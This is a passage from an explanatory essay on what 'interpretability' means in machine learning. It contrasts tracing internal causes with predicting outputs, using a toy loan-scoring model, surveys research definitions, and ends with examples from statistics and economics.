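# Interpretability as a Concept: Observing Cause and Effect Inside a System and Predicting Its Outputs

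## The definition and the terms it uses

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the degree to which people can understand how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs. The subject exists because engineers do not write most modern systems line by line. Instead, a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs fit the data, and this produces no explanation of what the finished numbers do. Researchers have several competing definitions of interpretability, but one of the most repeated comes from a popular article rather than a research paper. In December 2018, the data-science website KDnuggets published *Machine Learning Explainability vs Interpretability* by Richard Gall, a content manager at the technical publisher Packt. Gall described interpretability as "the extent to which a cause and effect can be observed within a system". He then restated this as how far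 someone can "predict what is going to happen, given a change in input or algorithmic parameters".

Gall's definition has two parts. In the *causal sense*, a system is interpretable to the extent that someone can identify which internal parts cause which effects. In the *predictive sense*, it is interpretable to the extent that someone can predict what it will output after a given change. Gall joins the two with "to put it another way", asserting that they are equivalent, but whether he is right has yet to be settled. Both senses are matters of degree, so if they are equivalent, every system must be interpretable to the same extent in each. Anyone who can trace a system's internal causes must be able to predict its outputs equally well, and vice versa.

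Gall offers no argument for this, though it hardly seems to need one for simple machines. *Understanding Interpretability*, an online tutorial, repeats both halves of the definition, citing Gall in a footnote, and gives the bicycle as an example of an interpretable system. Someone who sees how the chain connects the pedals to the back wheel also knows what will happen when the rider pedals faster.

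The definition also appears well beyond KDnuggets, but writers join its two halves differently. Stoyanovich and Lewis (2019), in *Teaching Responsible Data Science*, an academic paper about a course at New York University, give it almost word for word but use "or" (they credit four earlier research papers, none of them Gall's article). Gong, in *Explainability versus Interpretability*, a graduate student's web page, uses "stated differently". An AI-ethics glossary from Utrecht, under *Interpretability*, puts "and" between understanding the cause of a decision and consistently predicting a model's results. In September 2025, *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) still placed cause-and-effect understanding and output prediction side by side without saying how they relate. "And" requires both abilities, "or" might mean that either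 is enough, and only wording like "put another way" commits a writer to the two being the same.

### A loan model with six weights

A made-up example is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A lender scores loan applicants with a model that takes two numbers, both in thousands of dollars: annual income, x₁, and existing debt, x₂. From these the model computes two intermediate values and adds them up:

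h₁ = x₁ − x₂

h₂ = x₁ − 2x₂

score = h₁ + h₂

An applicant needs a score of 40 to get the loan. Someone with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 has h₁ = 30 and h₂ = 20, scores 50, and gets it.

A *model* is a function, written f(x; θ), that turns an *input* x into an *output*. Here the input is the pair (40, 10) and the output is 50. The model's behaviour depends on its *parameters* θ, also known as *weights*, which are numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model runs. The lender's model has six: 1 and −1 in the line for h₁, 1 and −2 in the line for h₂, and an unwritten 1 in front of each term of the final sum. The 30 and the 20 are *activations*, the intermediate values that a network computes between input and output, and they vary from applicant to applicant. Unlike this model, real networks also apply nonlinear functions between layers, and they are far bigger. IBM's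 *What are model parameters?* reports that the large models behind generative AI can have billions of parameters.

*Input-output behaviour* is the full record of which output goes with which input. It doesn't include how the model computes the output. For the lender's model, the formula score = 2x₁ − 3x₂ gives the whole record. An analyst who has this formula but doesn't know about h₁ and h₂ can still predict that if the applicant's debt rises from 10 to 15, the score will drop to 35 and the lender will refuse the loan.

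In machine learning, "predict" usually refers to what the model does, as when the lender's model predicts whether an applicant will repay. In Gall's definition, a person predicts the model's output. Anyone with the formula could do this perfectly even if the model were very bad at identifying who will repay.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, whereas observation only records the value it takes. Suppose the analyst wants to know what h₁ contributes to the score. She could search the lender's files for applicants whose h₁ was 0, meaning that their debt equals their income. One with an income of 40 and a debt of 40 has h₂ = −40 and a score of −40. Or she could return to the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10, overwrite h₁ with 0 during the computation, and change nothing else. Then h₂ stays at 20 and the score is 20. The scores differ because applicants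 in the files with a low h₁ have high debt, which also lowers h₂. Only overwriting isolates the effect of h₁. Gall's word "observed" is therefore imprecise, since finding causes usually takes more than observation, and testing for them inside a real network takes specialized skill.

Finally, *in-distribution* inputs are like those in the model's training data, and *out-of-distribution* inputs differ from them in kind. Suppose the lender trained its model on people earning between 20 and 150 with debts under 60. An applicant with an income of 3,000 and a debt of 1,900 is out-of-distribution. The formula still gives this applicant a high score (6,000 − 5,700 = 300), but the training data contains no evidence about whether such people repay. The analyst predicting the model has a similar problem. If she worked out 2x₁ − 3x₂ by watching the scores of ordinary applicants, she has good reason to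 trust it for ordinary applicants. But the model could contain an extra part that has no effect until debts pass 1,000, and she would never have seen its effect.

### "Within a system"

The phrase "cause and effect within a system" has two possible meanings, and a great deal hangs on the choice.

"Cause and effect" may mean that inputs cause outputs. For example, each extra thousand of debt lowers the applicant's score by 3. The analyst can establish this causal fact from the model's input-output behaviour, by changing the debt while keeping the income fixed, without examining the model's internals.

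Or it may mean that one internal part causes another, as h₁ and h₂ cause the final sum. Input-output behaviour does not contain that. Suppose a second lender computes h₁ as twice the income and h₂ as minus three times the debt, and then adds them:

| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x₁ − x₂ | 2x₁ |
| h₂ | x₁ − 2x₂ | −3x₂ |
| Score, as a formula | 2x₁ − 3x₂ | 2x₁ − 3x₂ |
| Score for income 40, debt 10 | 50 | 50 |
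| Same applicant, with h₁ set to 0 | 20 | −30 |

Both lenders' models give every applicant the same score, so no number of applications, real or invented, can distinguish them. They differ internally because h₁ carries only income in the second model but a mix of income and debt in the first. Overwriting h₁ with 0 in each model reveals this difference.

Published readings of "cause and effect" tend to refer to a system's inputs and outputs. Linardatos, Papastefanopoulos and Kotsiantis (2020), in *Explainable AI*, a survey of methods, describe cause-and-effect relationships between a system's inputs and its outputs. In their example from image recognition, a dominant pattern in the picture is part of the reason the system reports a certain object. They use a different word, explainability, for the system's internal logic. Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues (2026) repeat this reading for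 a medical audience in *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, but warn that the literature has no clear consensus on either term. The software company Domino's glossary entry, *Interpretability*, begins with observing cause and effect "within a model" and immediately explains this as knowing which inputs drive the predictions. A textbook from Gall's publisher, in the section *Understanding the difference between interpretability and explainability*, pairs "cause and effect" with "input and output" and goes further, holding that even an opaque model can count as interpretable.

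Another tradition uses the term for understanding the inside of a system. The entry on interpretability at the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, defines it as people's ability to understand a system's "inner workings". The entry treats the question of which pixels led a model to answer "horse" as a topic for particular subfields.

Which did Gall mean? His article does not settle it. He contrasts interpretability with explainability, which for him is the extent to which people can put a system's internal mechanics into human terms. A school science experiment, in his illustration, is interpretable insofar as the pupil can see what she is doing, and explainable only once she digs into the chemistry behind it. That seems to hand the inside of the system over to explainability. Yet in the same passage he describes interpretability as being able to "discern the mechanics" without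 necessarily knowing why, and mechanics are inside. The techniques he recommends are just as mixed. One of them, LIME, fits a simple model to a complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single prediction, which takes only inputs and outputs. Another, DeepLIFT, works backwards from the output through the individual neurons. (Nor can a reader lean on the word "explainability" to sort this out. According to the second edition of the Packt textbook, many academics use the two terms the other way round.)

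If "within a system" covers only inputs and outputs, then "to put it another way" is nearly true but not very interesting, because knowing exactly how each input changes the output is almost the same as being able to predict the output. The equivalence becomes a substantive claim when the causes are internal, and the example of the two lenders already suggests a problem with it. That is why the causal sense, as defined above, concerns internal parts.

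### "Algorithmic parameters"

The other loose phrase is "algorithmic parameters". Most people who work with neural networks would take it to mean the learned weights. But engineers also choose settings before training starts, such as the number and size of a network's layers, and these are usually called *hyperparameters*. According to the *hyperparameters* entry in the Statistics for HCI glossary, people often choose them by hand, from experience or rules of thumb. Ordinary usage is inconsistent. IBM cautions readers not to confuse learned parameters with hyperparameters, then in the next sentence calls both "types of parameters". The developers of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library for Python, mostly use "parameter" for the settings, and their glossary states that this is not the statistical sense of the word. Gall may also have had settings in mind, because elsewhere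 in the article he advises teams to debate how each feature of an algorithm "should be set", and people don't set a million learned weights that way.

The two readings call for very different predictions. One concerns a change to a learned weight. If someone changes the −2 in the first lender's model to −1, then for the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10, h₂ goes from 20 to 30, the score goes from 50 to 60, and nothing else changes. A large network requires a longer calculation, but the problem is of the same kind. The new output is f(x; θ′), where θ′ is the old list of weights with one entry changed.

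The first lender's engineer changes a setting so that the model computes three intermediate values instead of two, then trains it again. The new model has nine weights, which need not resemble the old six. If λ is the settings, D the training data and T the training procedure, then θ = T(λ, D). Predicting the effect of changing λ to λ′ means predicting f(x; T(λ′, D)), which requires a person to foresee how training will turn out. Knowing every weight in the old model and what each one does may not help much.

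Even within one library, settings vary widely in how predictable their effects are. A random forest is a model that combines many decision trees. In scikit-learn, one of its settings is `random_state`, a number that governs the random choices made during training. Changing that number alone can produce a different forest from the same data, and it is hard to see how understanding the old forest would let anyone predict how the new one will treat a borderline applicant. Another setting, `n_jobs`, controls only how much of the work the computer does in parallel. Changing it has no effect on the learned model, so it is easy to predict that the outputs will stay the same. A person's score on the predictive half of Gall's definition therefore depends heavily on which "parameters" the examiner changes.

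## How machine learning researchers define interpretability

Gall joined two ideas that machine-learning researchers usually state separately. Christoph Molnar's online textbook first defines interpretability as "the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a ...", which he takes from the computer scientist Tim Miller. He then defines it as the degree to which a human can "consistently predict the model's result", which he takes from Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo. *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019) quotes the same pair. The original sources differ in more than wording, but Molnar doesn't compare the two definitions, so a reader could easily take them for the same idea.

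### Predicting the result

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, call a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". The textbook version uses "consistently" instead. This matters a little, because a person can be consistently wrong and because the textbook version omits the requirement of speed.

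Their method summarises a large collection of images by picking out *prototypes*, which are typical examples, and *criticisms*, which are unusual examples that the prototypes fail to represent. To test it, they showed four people sample images from six groups of similar animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and then asked which group a new image belonged to. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

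| What the participant saw | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| A random sample of images | 55% | 1.31 |
| A hundred images of each species | 56% | 1.86 |

With so few participants and such large variation between answers, these numbers are only suggestive. Jitkrittum (2017), presenting the paper to a journal club, listed the "3-4 human subjects" among his questions about it. Still, the people who saw the most images did no better than those who saw a random handful, so more information doesn't necessarily help people predict. Adding criticisms made people more accurate but slower, so the two parts of the definition favor different conditions, and the definition doesn't specify how to weigh accuracy against speed.

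The participants predicted how a set of images was divided into groups, not the output of a trained classifier. Molnar's phrase "the model's result" therefore extends the definition to a task that this experiment didn't measure, though the extension is natural and is the one relevant to this report.

### Understanding the cause

The wording of the causal definition also varies between quotations. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) uses "observer" where Molnar uses "human". *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) refers to "the causes of a prediction" and credits a 2017 survey by Biran and Cotton alongside Miller. These differences are harmless, but it is harder to settle what counts as a cause.

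Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology, on how people explain things to each other. He found that people rarely want the complete cause of an event. They ask why one thing happened instead of another, and they accept one or two causes out of many. For example, an applicant to the first lender with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores 35 and needs 40. If she asks why the lender refused her instead of approving her, it can answer that her debt was too high. This answer is true, and Miller's research suggests it is the kind she wants, but it doesn't mention h₁ or h₂. A person can therefore understand "the cause of a decision" from inputs alone. Miller's definition is about causes, but it requires less than the causal sense, which also requires understanding the internal causes.

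In an essay for general readers, Miller (2019) wrote that someone should be able to understand both why a system made a decision and how to change the inputs to get a different one. The second ability is a kind of prediction.

Causes inside a model can also differ from causes in the world. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma, probably because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. An analyst who finds that an entry for asthma lowers the predicted risk has correctly identified a cause of the model's output, but she would be wrong to conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia. Both of Gall's senses of interpretability concern the model, so a model can be fully interpretable and still lead its users to false conclusions about medicine.

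### Understandable terms and relevant knowledge

Two other influential definitions don't specify either sense. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) drew on a dictionary to define interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". They didn't say what to present, so it could be a mechanism, a rule of thumb for guessing outputs, or something else.

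They were more specific about measurement, and proposed three experiments that need only ordinary volunteers:

- In *binary forced choice*, a person sees two explanations and picks the better one.
- In *forward simulation*, a person gets an explanation and an input and must work out the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.
- In *counterfactual simulation*, a person gets an explanation, an input and an output, and must find a change that would produce a different output.

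For the refused applicant, counterfactual simulation means working out that the lender would approve her if her debt fell to about 13.3 or her income rose to 42.5. Anyone with the formula 2x₁ − 3x₂ can do this, and the answer is the same for both lenders even though their internal workings differ. Forward and counterfactual simulation both test the predictive sense. Forced choice tests which explanation people prefer, and they may prefer one that doesn't help them predict outputs. None of the three requires knowing what any internal part does. A researcher who adopts this neutral definition and then runs the suggested experiments will, in practice, be measuring prediction.

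Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) approached interpretability from the perspective of data analysis. The preprint of their paper, *Interpretable machine learning*, defines its subject as using models to extract "relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data", where knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into its problem. The version that Molnar quotes also covers relationships "learned by the model", so researchers can study the pneumonia model itself as well as use it to study patients.

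Murdoch and colleagues also separate two kinds of accuracy. *Predictive accuracy* is how well the model fits the data, not how well a person can predict its outputs. *Descriptive accuracy* is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. In defining descriptive accuracy, they don't specify whether an interpretation must get the model's internal steps right or only the relationship between its inputs and outputs.

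### Lipton's transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton's classification, the best known, divides the properties that people call interpretability into *transparency*, which concerns how a model works, and *post-hoc explanation*, which covers whatever else people can learn from a trained model. Transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts, or the procedure that trained it.

*Simulatability* is transparency of the whole model. In Lipton's strict version, a person must be able to work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. The first lender's model easily meets this standard. Someone who works through it for an income of 40 and a debt of 10 gets the output, 50, and sees the 30 and the 20 that produced it. She can also redo the sum with h₁ set to 0. Working through a model this small satisfies both the causal and predictive senses of interpretability,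 which is probably why Gall's "to put it another way" sounds right. If simulatability means only that a person can work out or guess the output by any available method, a model can satisfy the predictive sense without the causal one, because she might never see the 30 and the 20.

Even the strict version can mean two things, that a person can hold the whole model in mind or that a person can follow a single prediction. A decision tree, a model that sorts cases by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, shows the difference. A tree that asks 20 questions in a row can have more than a million endings. Following one applicant through it takes 20 steps, but nobody could hold the whole tree in mind. Lipton therefore suggests distinguishing the size of a model from the work needed for a single prediction. He also rejects the common view that some types of model are interpretable by nature, because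 a linear model with enough inputs may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

*Decomposability* is transparency of a model's parts, meaning that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a branch of a decision tree might stand for "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". This is closest to the causal sense of interpretability, and a model can have it even when it is too large for a person to simulate. An analyst might understand each of 10,000 labelled weights in a linear model without being able to add up their effects in her head. However, Lipton warns that intuitive labels are fragile. The weight connecting vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or weak immunity.

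*Algorithmic transparency* concerns what can be proved about training. For a linear model, a mathematician can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton notes that researchers have no such guarantee for deep networks. The guarantee is relevant if "algorithmic parameters" means settings, because someone then has to predict what a retrained model will do. It helps with that prediction but isn't enough to make it, because a proof that there is only one solution doesn't show what the solution is.

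Post-hoc explanations may reveal nothing about how a system works. They include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected an output, and similar past cases that a system cites to support a diagnosis. A doctor who sees enough of those cases might become good at predicting the system's next diagnosis while knowing nothing about how it reaches one. Lipton draws a comparison with people, who explain their decisions in words although their brains are black boxes. Humans are interpretable by the standard of post-hoc explanation, but not by any of his three standards of transparency.

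Lipton's scheme covers both of Gall's senses of interpretability, but its categories don't match them one to one. Strict simulatability lets a person both observe cause and effect inside a model and predict its outputs. Decomposability helps more with observing causes, and a post-hoc explanation can help a person predict outputs without revealing any internal cause.

### Models that are understandable as built

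Explanations after the fact can leave out the mechanism, so one response is to use models that don't need them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best known advocate of this view. In the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she and her colleagues criticize review papers for failing to distinguish explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model. Someone who explains a black box has to consider both the model and the explanation, which may not match. Murdoch and colleagues concede that interpretation methods often give an imperfect picture of what a complicated model has learned. The six-weight loan model has no such gap, because an analyst reads the same formulas that compute the score.

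In their 2019 article "Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?", Rudin and Joanna Radin answered the usual objection that simple models are less accurate. *Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn’t excuse your uninterpretable model* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, retells their main story, in which a team entered a competition on explaining black boxes and realised that a simpler model would do instead. The post also quotes a concession that simple models have yet to match black boxes in some areas.

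One anecdote isn't enough to establish how often this happens. But the disagreement is smaller than it looks, and *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) helps explain why. In their account, an interpretable model gives up *expressivity*, the range of functions it can represent. If the pattern in the data is simple, the extra range is useless and giving it up doesn't reduce accuracy. Their example of the opposite case is language, whose structure is complex and unknown. Rudin's argument is therefore strong for tasks like loan scoring but much less helpful for large language models. Lipton's point about size also applies to Rudin's argument, because a model built from readable rules stops being understandable when it has enough of them.

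### Recent definitions that separate the senses

For large networks that nobody designed to be readable, several recent authors draw the line explicitly. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes *behavioural interpretability*, which analyses a system's inputs and outputs, from *mechanistic interpretability*, which analyses its internal mechanisms. (For Chalmers, a philosopher, interpretability is something researchers do. In Gall's definition it is a property that systems have.)

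Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) express the same division mathematically in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety. Behavioural interpretability studies a model f_θ through pairs (x, f_θ(x)), with x taken from a finite test set. Mechanistic interpretability examines the activations, and the parameters that produce them, to find out how the model computes its output. A mechanistic analysis must engage with the model's internals and support causal claims through interventions. The second criterion excludes a lot of work that looks inside networks. For example, researchers can train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to read a property off a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network might not use it. To find out, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

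The distinction between "behavioural" and "mechanistic" is close to the one between the predictive and causal senses, but the first describes what a researcher examines and the second describes what she can do afterwards. Someone who studies only behaviour can still establish a cause, such as that debt lowers the score, and someone who studies mechanisms may hope to use them for prediction. Barez and colleagues list predicting behaviour among the aims of mechanistic interpretability but not in its definition, so research that found the mechanism but failed to predict the model would still count.

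Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require something of both kinds. In their account a valid explanation must meet four conditions:

- *Model-level*: it concerns the network itself and not the surrounding software, such as the procedure that picks a word from a language model's output probabilities.
- *Ontic*: it refers to real entities in the network and not to convenient fictions.
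- *Causal-mechanistic*: it traces a continuous chain from cause to effect, with no unexplained gaps.
- *Falsifiable*: evidence could show it to be wrong. In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, spell this out as yielding "testable predictions".

There would be little reason to list the last two separately if tracing causes automatically made prediction possible. Falsifiability, though, is much weaker than the predictive sense. If an explanation of the first lender's model implies a score of 20 when someone sets h₁ to 0, researchers can test that prediction, but having the explanation doesn't necessarily let them predict the model's outputs in general.

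Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give the clearest statement of how two explanations can agree on outputs and differ on causes. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it produces the same outputs as the model. It has *explanatory faithfulness* to the extent that its intermediate values match the model's activations at each layer, over some distribution of data. Suppose an analyst offers the second lender's calculation as an explanation of the first lender's model. For an income of 40 and a debt of 10, her explanation gives intermediate values of 80 and −30, where the model has 30 and 20. Both pairs add up to 50. Her explanation has perfect behavioural faithfulness for every possible applicant, and it is wrong about what happens inside. (Matching values is still a comparison by observation. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a network, compares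 the effects of interventions as well.)

Gambhir and colleagues, writing for physicists, combine these senses by defining a model as interpretable to the extent that people can work out, at least roughly, what goes on inside it and how it arrives at an output. They then ask whether people can tell what parts of the function represent, and whether they can roughly describe how outputs depend on inputs and parameters. These questions could have different answers, as their discussion of Newton's law of gravity comes close to showing. They consider the law equally interpretable whatever value the gravitational constant has, because interpretability depends on the law's form. A physicist with the wrong constant could still predict that closed orbits exist, but she would get the strength of every force wrong.

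Different definitions of interpretability lead to different conclusions about the same system. Gambhir and colleagues rank a proprietary language model as completely uninterpretable to outside users, who can't inspect it. Under the definitions used by Chalmers and by Barez and colleagues, those users could do behavioural interpretability by sending the model inputs and recording its outputs.

### Interpretability and explainability

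Much of the confusion comes from the related term *explainability*. Some authors, including Molnar and Miller, treat the two as synonyms. Miller uses both for how well a person could understand a system's decisions, and reserves "explanation" for the act of explaining a decision to someone. Authors who distinguish the two terms disagree about how they differ.

| | Interpretability | Explainability |
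|---|---|---|
| Gall | Observing cause and effect, or predicting results | Putting the internal mechanics into human terms |
| Chalmers | Explanation for scientists and other theorists | Explanation for ordinary people, such as patients |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Understanding the model's structure and inner workings | Connecting the model to existing scientific knowledge |

Gall assigns a model's internal mechanics to explainability, while the physicists assign them to interpretability. In the physicists' scheme, a formula for how dark matter is spread around a galaxy can be interpretable without being explainable, because astrophysicists know what each parameter does to the curve but not why the curve has that shape. Chalmers's distinction depends on the audience, not on mechanics as such.

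Rudin and her colleagues report that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa, which makes the literature hard to follow "even for us". Readers can't tell from the word alone which sense an author means, so they have to look at what the author counts as success.

### Whether the word names anything

Lipton observed that authors kept calling their models interpretable without defining the term. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". His survey of the literature supported the second explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim likewise found that researchers were relying on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Definitions still vary. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, reports that an interpretable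 model may be one that a person can contemplate all at once, or one whose components a person can manipulate in targeted ways. It adds that people perceive a model as more interpretable when they feel they could code it by hand.

If the sceptics are right, a sentence like "linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not" is neither true nor false until someone specifies which ability "interpretable" refers to. This is a good objection to using the word without qualification, and it also counts against Gall's definition, which treats two abilities as one.

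Observing cause and effect inside a system and predicting its outputs are still abilities worth studying. Kim and colleagues measured how often and how quickly people predicted results, and the criteria of Barez and colleagues show what evidence a causal claim needs. Lipton wanted researchers to disentangle the ideas, not abandon them. The ideas also serve different needs. In *interpretability techniques*, guidance for the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, Ward separates understanding a system retrospectively, to find out what went wrong and why, from understanding it prospectively, to predict and prevent harm.

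Even when the two senses of interpretability are separated, neither can be reduced to a single number. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* notes that what is interpretable to one person may not be to another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." An analyst who can estimate every loan score to within five points can predict the decision for an applicant who scores 80, but not for one who scores 41, which is too close to the cutoff. Whether the lender's model is interpretable to her, even in the predictive sense, depends on which applicants' decisions she has to predict and how large an error she can accept.

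## What interpretation means in statistics

When statisticians interpret a model, they usually want to learn about what it describes, such as patients, buyers or voters. Understanding the model's own calculations is a separate task, which takes little effort when the model is a simple formula.

### Reading a coefficient

A *regression* is a formula, fitted to data, that gives the expected outcome for cases with given characteristics. The number that multiplies a characteristic, its *coefficient*, is the difference in expected outcome between cases that differ by one unit in that characteristic and match on all the others in the formula. To interpret this difference as the effect of changing the characteristic in a single case, the analyst must add assumptions about causes.

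Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, borrows an example about whether health insurance makes people visit the doctor more. With some made-up numbers, and equally many people in each column, the problem looks like this:

| | Uninsured | Insured |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per year, healthy people | 2 | 3 |
| Visits per year, sick people | 7 | 8 |
| Share who are sick | 20% | 60% |
| Average visits per year | 3 | 6 |

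A regression on insurance alone gives visits = 3 + 3 × insured. The coefficient of 3 correctly describes the difference in average visits between insured and uninsured people, and it is the right one for predicting a stranger's visits from their insurance status. But insuring an uninsured person would add only one visit. The other two come from sick people being more likely to buy insurance. If the analyst adds health to the regression, the coefficient on insurance drops to 1, the causal effect. She can do this only if someone measured health, and she still has to assume that no other common cause is missing, which she can't test by collecting more records of the same kind.

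Social scientists routinely make such assumptions. Shmueli observes that they mostly test causal hypotheses by fitting ordinary regressions to observational data, and justify this by saying that "the theory itself provides the causality".

### The pneumonia model

The pneumonia model that Lipton used as a warning is the best-known case of a readable model that misleads. Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) made it famous in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, but the work began in the mid-1990s, when researchers compared several methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The predictions were meant to help send low-risk patients home with antibiotics and high-risk patients to hospital, according to Caruana's lecture slides, *Transparent ML* (2017).

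A neural network was the most accurate method. Another method, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors thought the pattern was probably real. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk, gives their explanation that people with asthma notice breathing trouble early, reach care sooner and get more aggressive treatment. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler method whose coefficients people can inspect. The network had been trained on the same records, so it had presumably learned the same pattern, and nobody could check what else it had learned.

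Made-up death rates show why the pattern is both accurate and dangerous:

| Deaths per 100 patients | Ordinary care | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | 10 | 4 |
| With asthma | 20 | 6 |

Suppose a hospital gives intensive care to every patient with asthma and to nobody else. Its records show 6 deaths per 100 among patients with asthma and 10 among the rest, so a regression gives deaths per 100 = 10 − 4 × asthma. The formula will stay accurate as long as the doctors treat people the same way. Then the hospital starts using the formula to decide who needs intensive care. Patients with asthma have the lowest predicted risk, so they get ordinary care, and 20 in 100 die, while the formula still predicts 6.

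The −4 is more than a correlation. Under the old rules, having asthma lowered a patient's chance of dying in this hospital, because it got them into intensive care. But this effect depends on how doctors decide whom to treat, and using the formula changes how they decide.

Adding intensive care to the regression wouldn't help, because asthma and intensive care always go together in this hospital's records. The records fit two theories equally well: that asthma is dangerous and intensive care saves lives, or that asthma protects people and intensive care does nothing. The explanation is therefore non-identifiable from the data, and the doctors could choose between the theories only because of their medical knowledge.

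The formula is interpretable in both of Gall's senses, but "asthma lowers the risk" only describes how it calculates risk and is wrong as a guide to treatment. In the real case, readability helped because it let doctors notice the rule and question it, but they needed outside knowledge to see what was wrong.

### When a plot of the model describes the world

Most machine-learning models have no single coefficient for each input. Analysts often use a *partial dependence plot* instead. To make one, the analyst sets the chosen input to some value for every case in the data, leaves the other inputs alone and averages the model's outputs. She then repeats this for other values. *Causality Learning* (2020) gives the formula, in which x_S is the chosen input and X_C stands for all the others:

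f̂_S(x_S) = E[f̂(x_S, X_C)]

The plot always shows how an input causally affects the model's output, because the analyst changed that input and recorded the result. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that the plot shows the *natural direct effect* on the output, which is the effect of changing one input while every other input keeps its original value.

Zhao and Hastie showed in 2021 that the plot also estimates the causal effect of the chosen input on the real outcome if the other inputs satisfy the *back-door criterion*, and *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) restates this condition. Roughly, the other inputs must account for every common cause of the chosen input and the outcome, and must not include anything that the chosen input affects. The model must also fit the data well.

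In the insurance example, a model that uses both insurance and health meets this condition if health is the only common cause. Overall, 40% of people are sick, so setting everyone to "insured" gives an average of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5 visits, and setting everyone to "uninsured" gives 4. The plot rises by 1, which is the true effect. For a model that uses insurance alone, the plot rises by 3. Both plots describe their models accurately, but only the first shows the true effect of insurance, and a reader couldn't tell which one does from the plots alone.

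Even if asthma and death have no common causes, so that the condition is met, the problem at the hospital remains. The plot shows the effect of asthma under the treatment rules that produced the data.

Inputs can also affect each other outside the model. The refused loan applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 15 and a score of 35. If her income rises by 5, the lender's formula gives a score of 45 and she gets the loan. But if the extra income comes from a job that is a long drive away, and she has to borrow 4 to buy a car, her score is 2 × 45 − 3 × 19 = 33, lower than before. *Causal Dependence Plots* proposes a *total dependence plot*, which lets the other inputs respond as they would in reality. To draw it, the analyst needs a causal model of applicants' lives, which the lender's six weights don't provide.

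### The car and the throttle

Economists worked on this problem decades earlier, because governments wanted to know what new policies would do. In 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo illustrated it with a car. Someone who runs speed tests on a flat, dry road can find a very accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed. The relation is enough to drive at any chosen speed, but it doesn't explain how the car works inside, and it may fail as soon as some working part changes. Under the test conditions, the car is interpretable to this driver only in the predictive sense, not the causal one.

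Haavelmo said such a relation has little *autonomy*, a term he took from his colleague Ragnar Frisch, because it holds only while many other relations hold too. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much more autonomy, since each describes how some part of the car works whatever happens to the other parts. Despite its low autonomy, the pedal relation could hold for years if nobody touches the engine, so a long run of correct predictions is weak evidence that it will still hold after a repair.

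He also noticed that economic data from a given period often follow simpler relations than theory would suggest. Economists are then tempted to choose the simplest model that fits and drop the parts of the theory that seem unnecessary, but these may be the parts that would have explained a later break in those relations.

### Structural and reduced-form models

Economists still use two terms for Haavelmo's distinction. A *structural* model has a separate equation for each mechanism, such as how buyers respond to prices. A *reduced-form* model expresses the outcomes directly in terms of variables determined outside the system. In the loan example, the formulas for h₁, h₂ and their sum are structural equations for the calculation, and score = 2x₁ − 3x₂ is the reduced form.

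Which of these an economist needs depends on the question, as Jacob Marschak argued in 1953. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, retells his main example, a tax on a product that nobody has taxed before. Suppose the product is a fruit, with P for its price and Q for the quantity sold:

Buyers: Q = a − 4P

Sellers: Q = P + s

Here a goes up with buyers' incomes and s goes up with good weather. Solving the two equations gives the reduced form:

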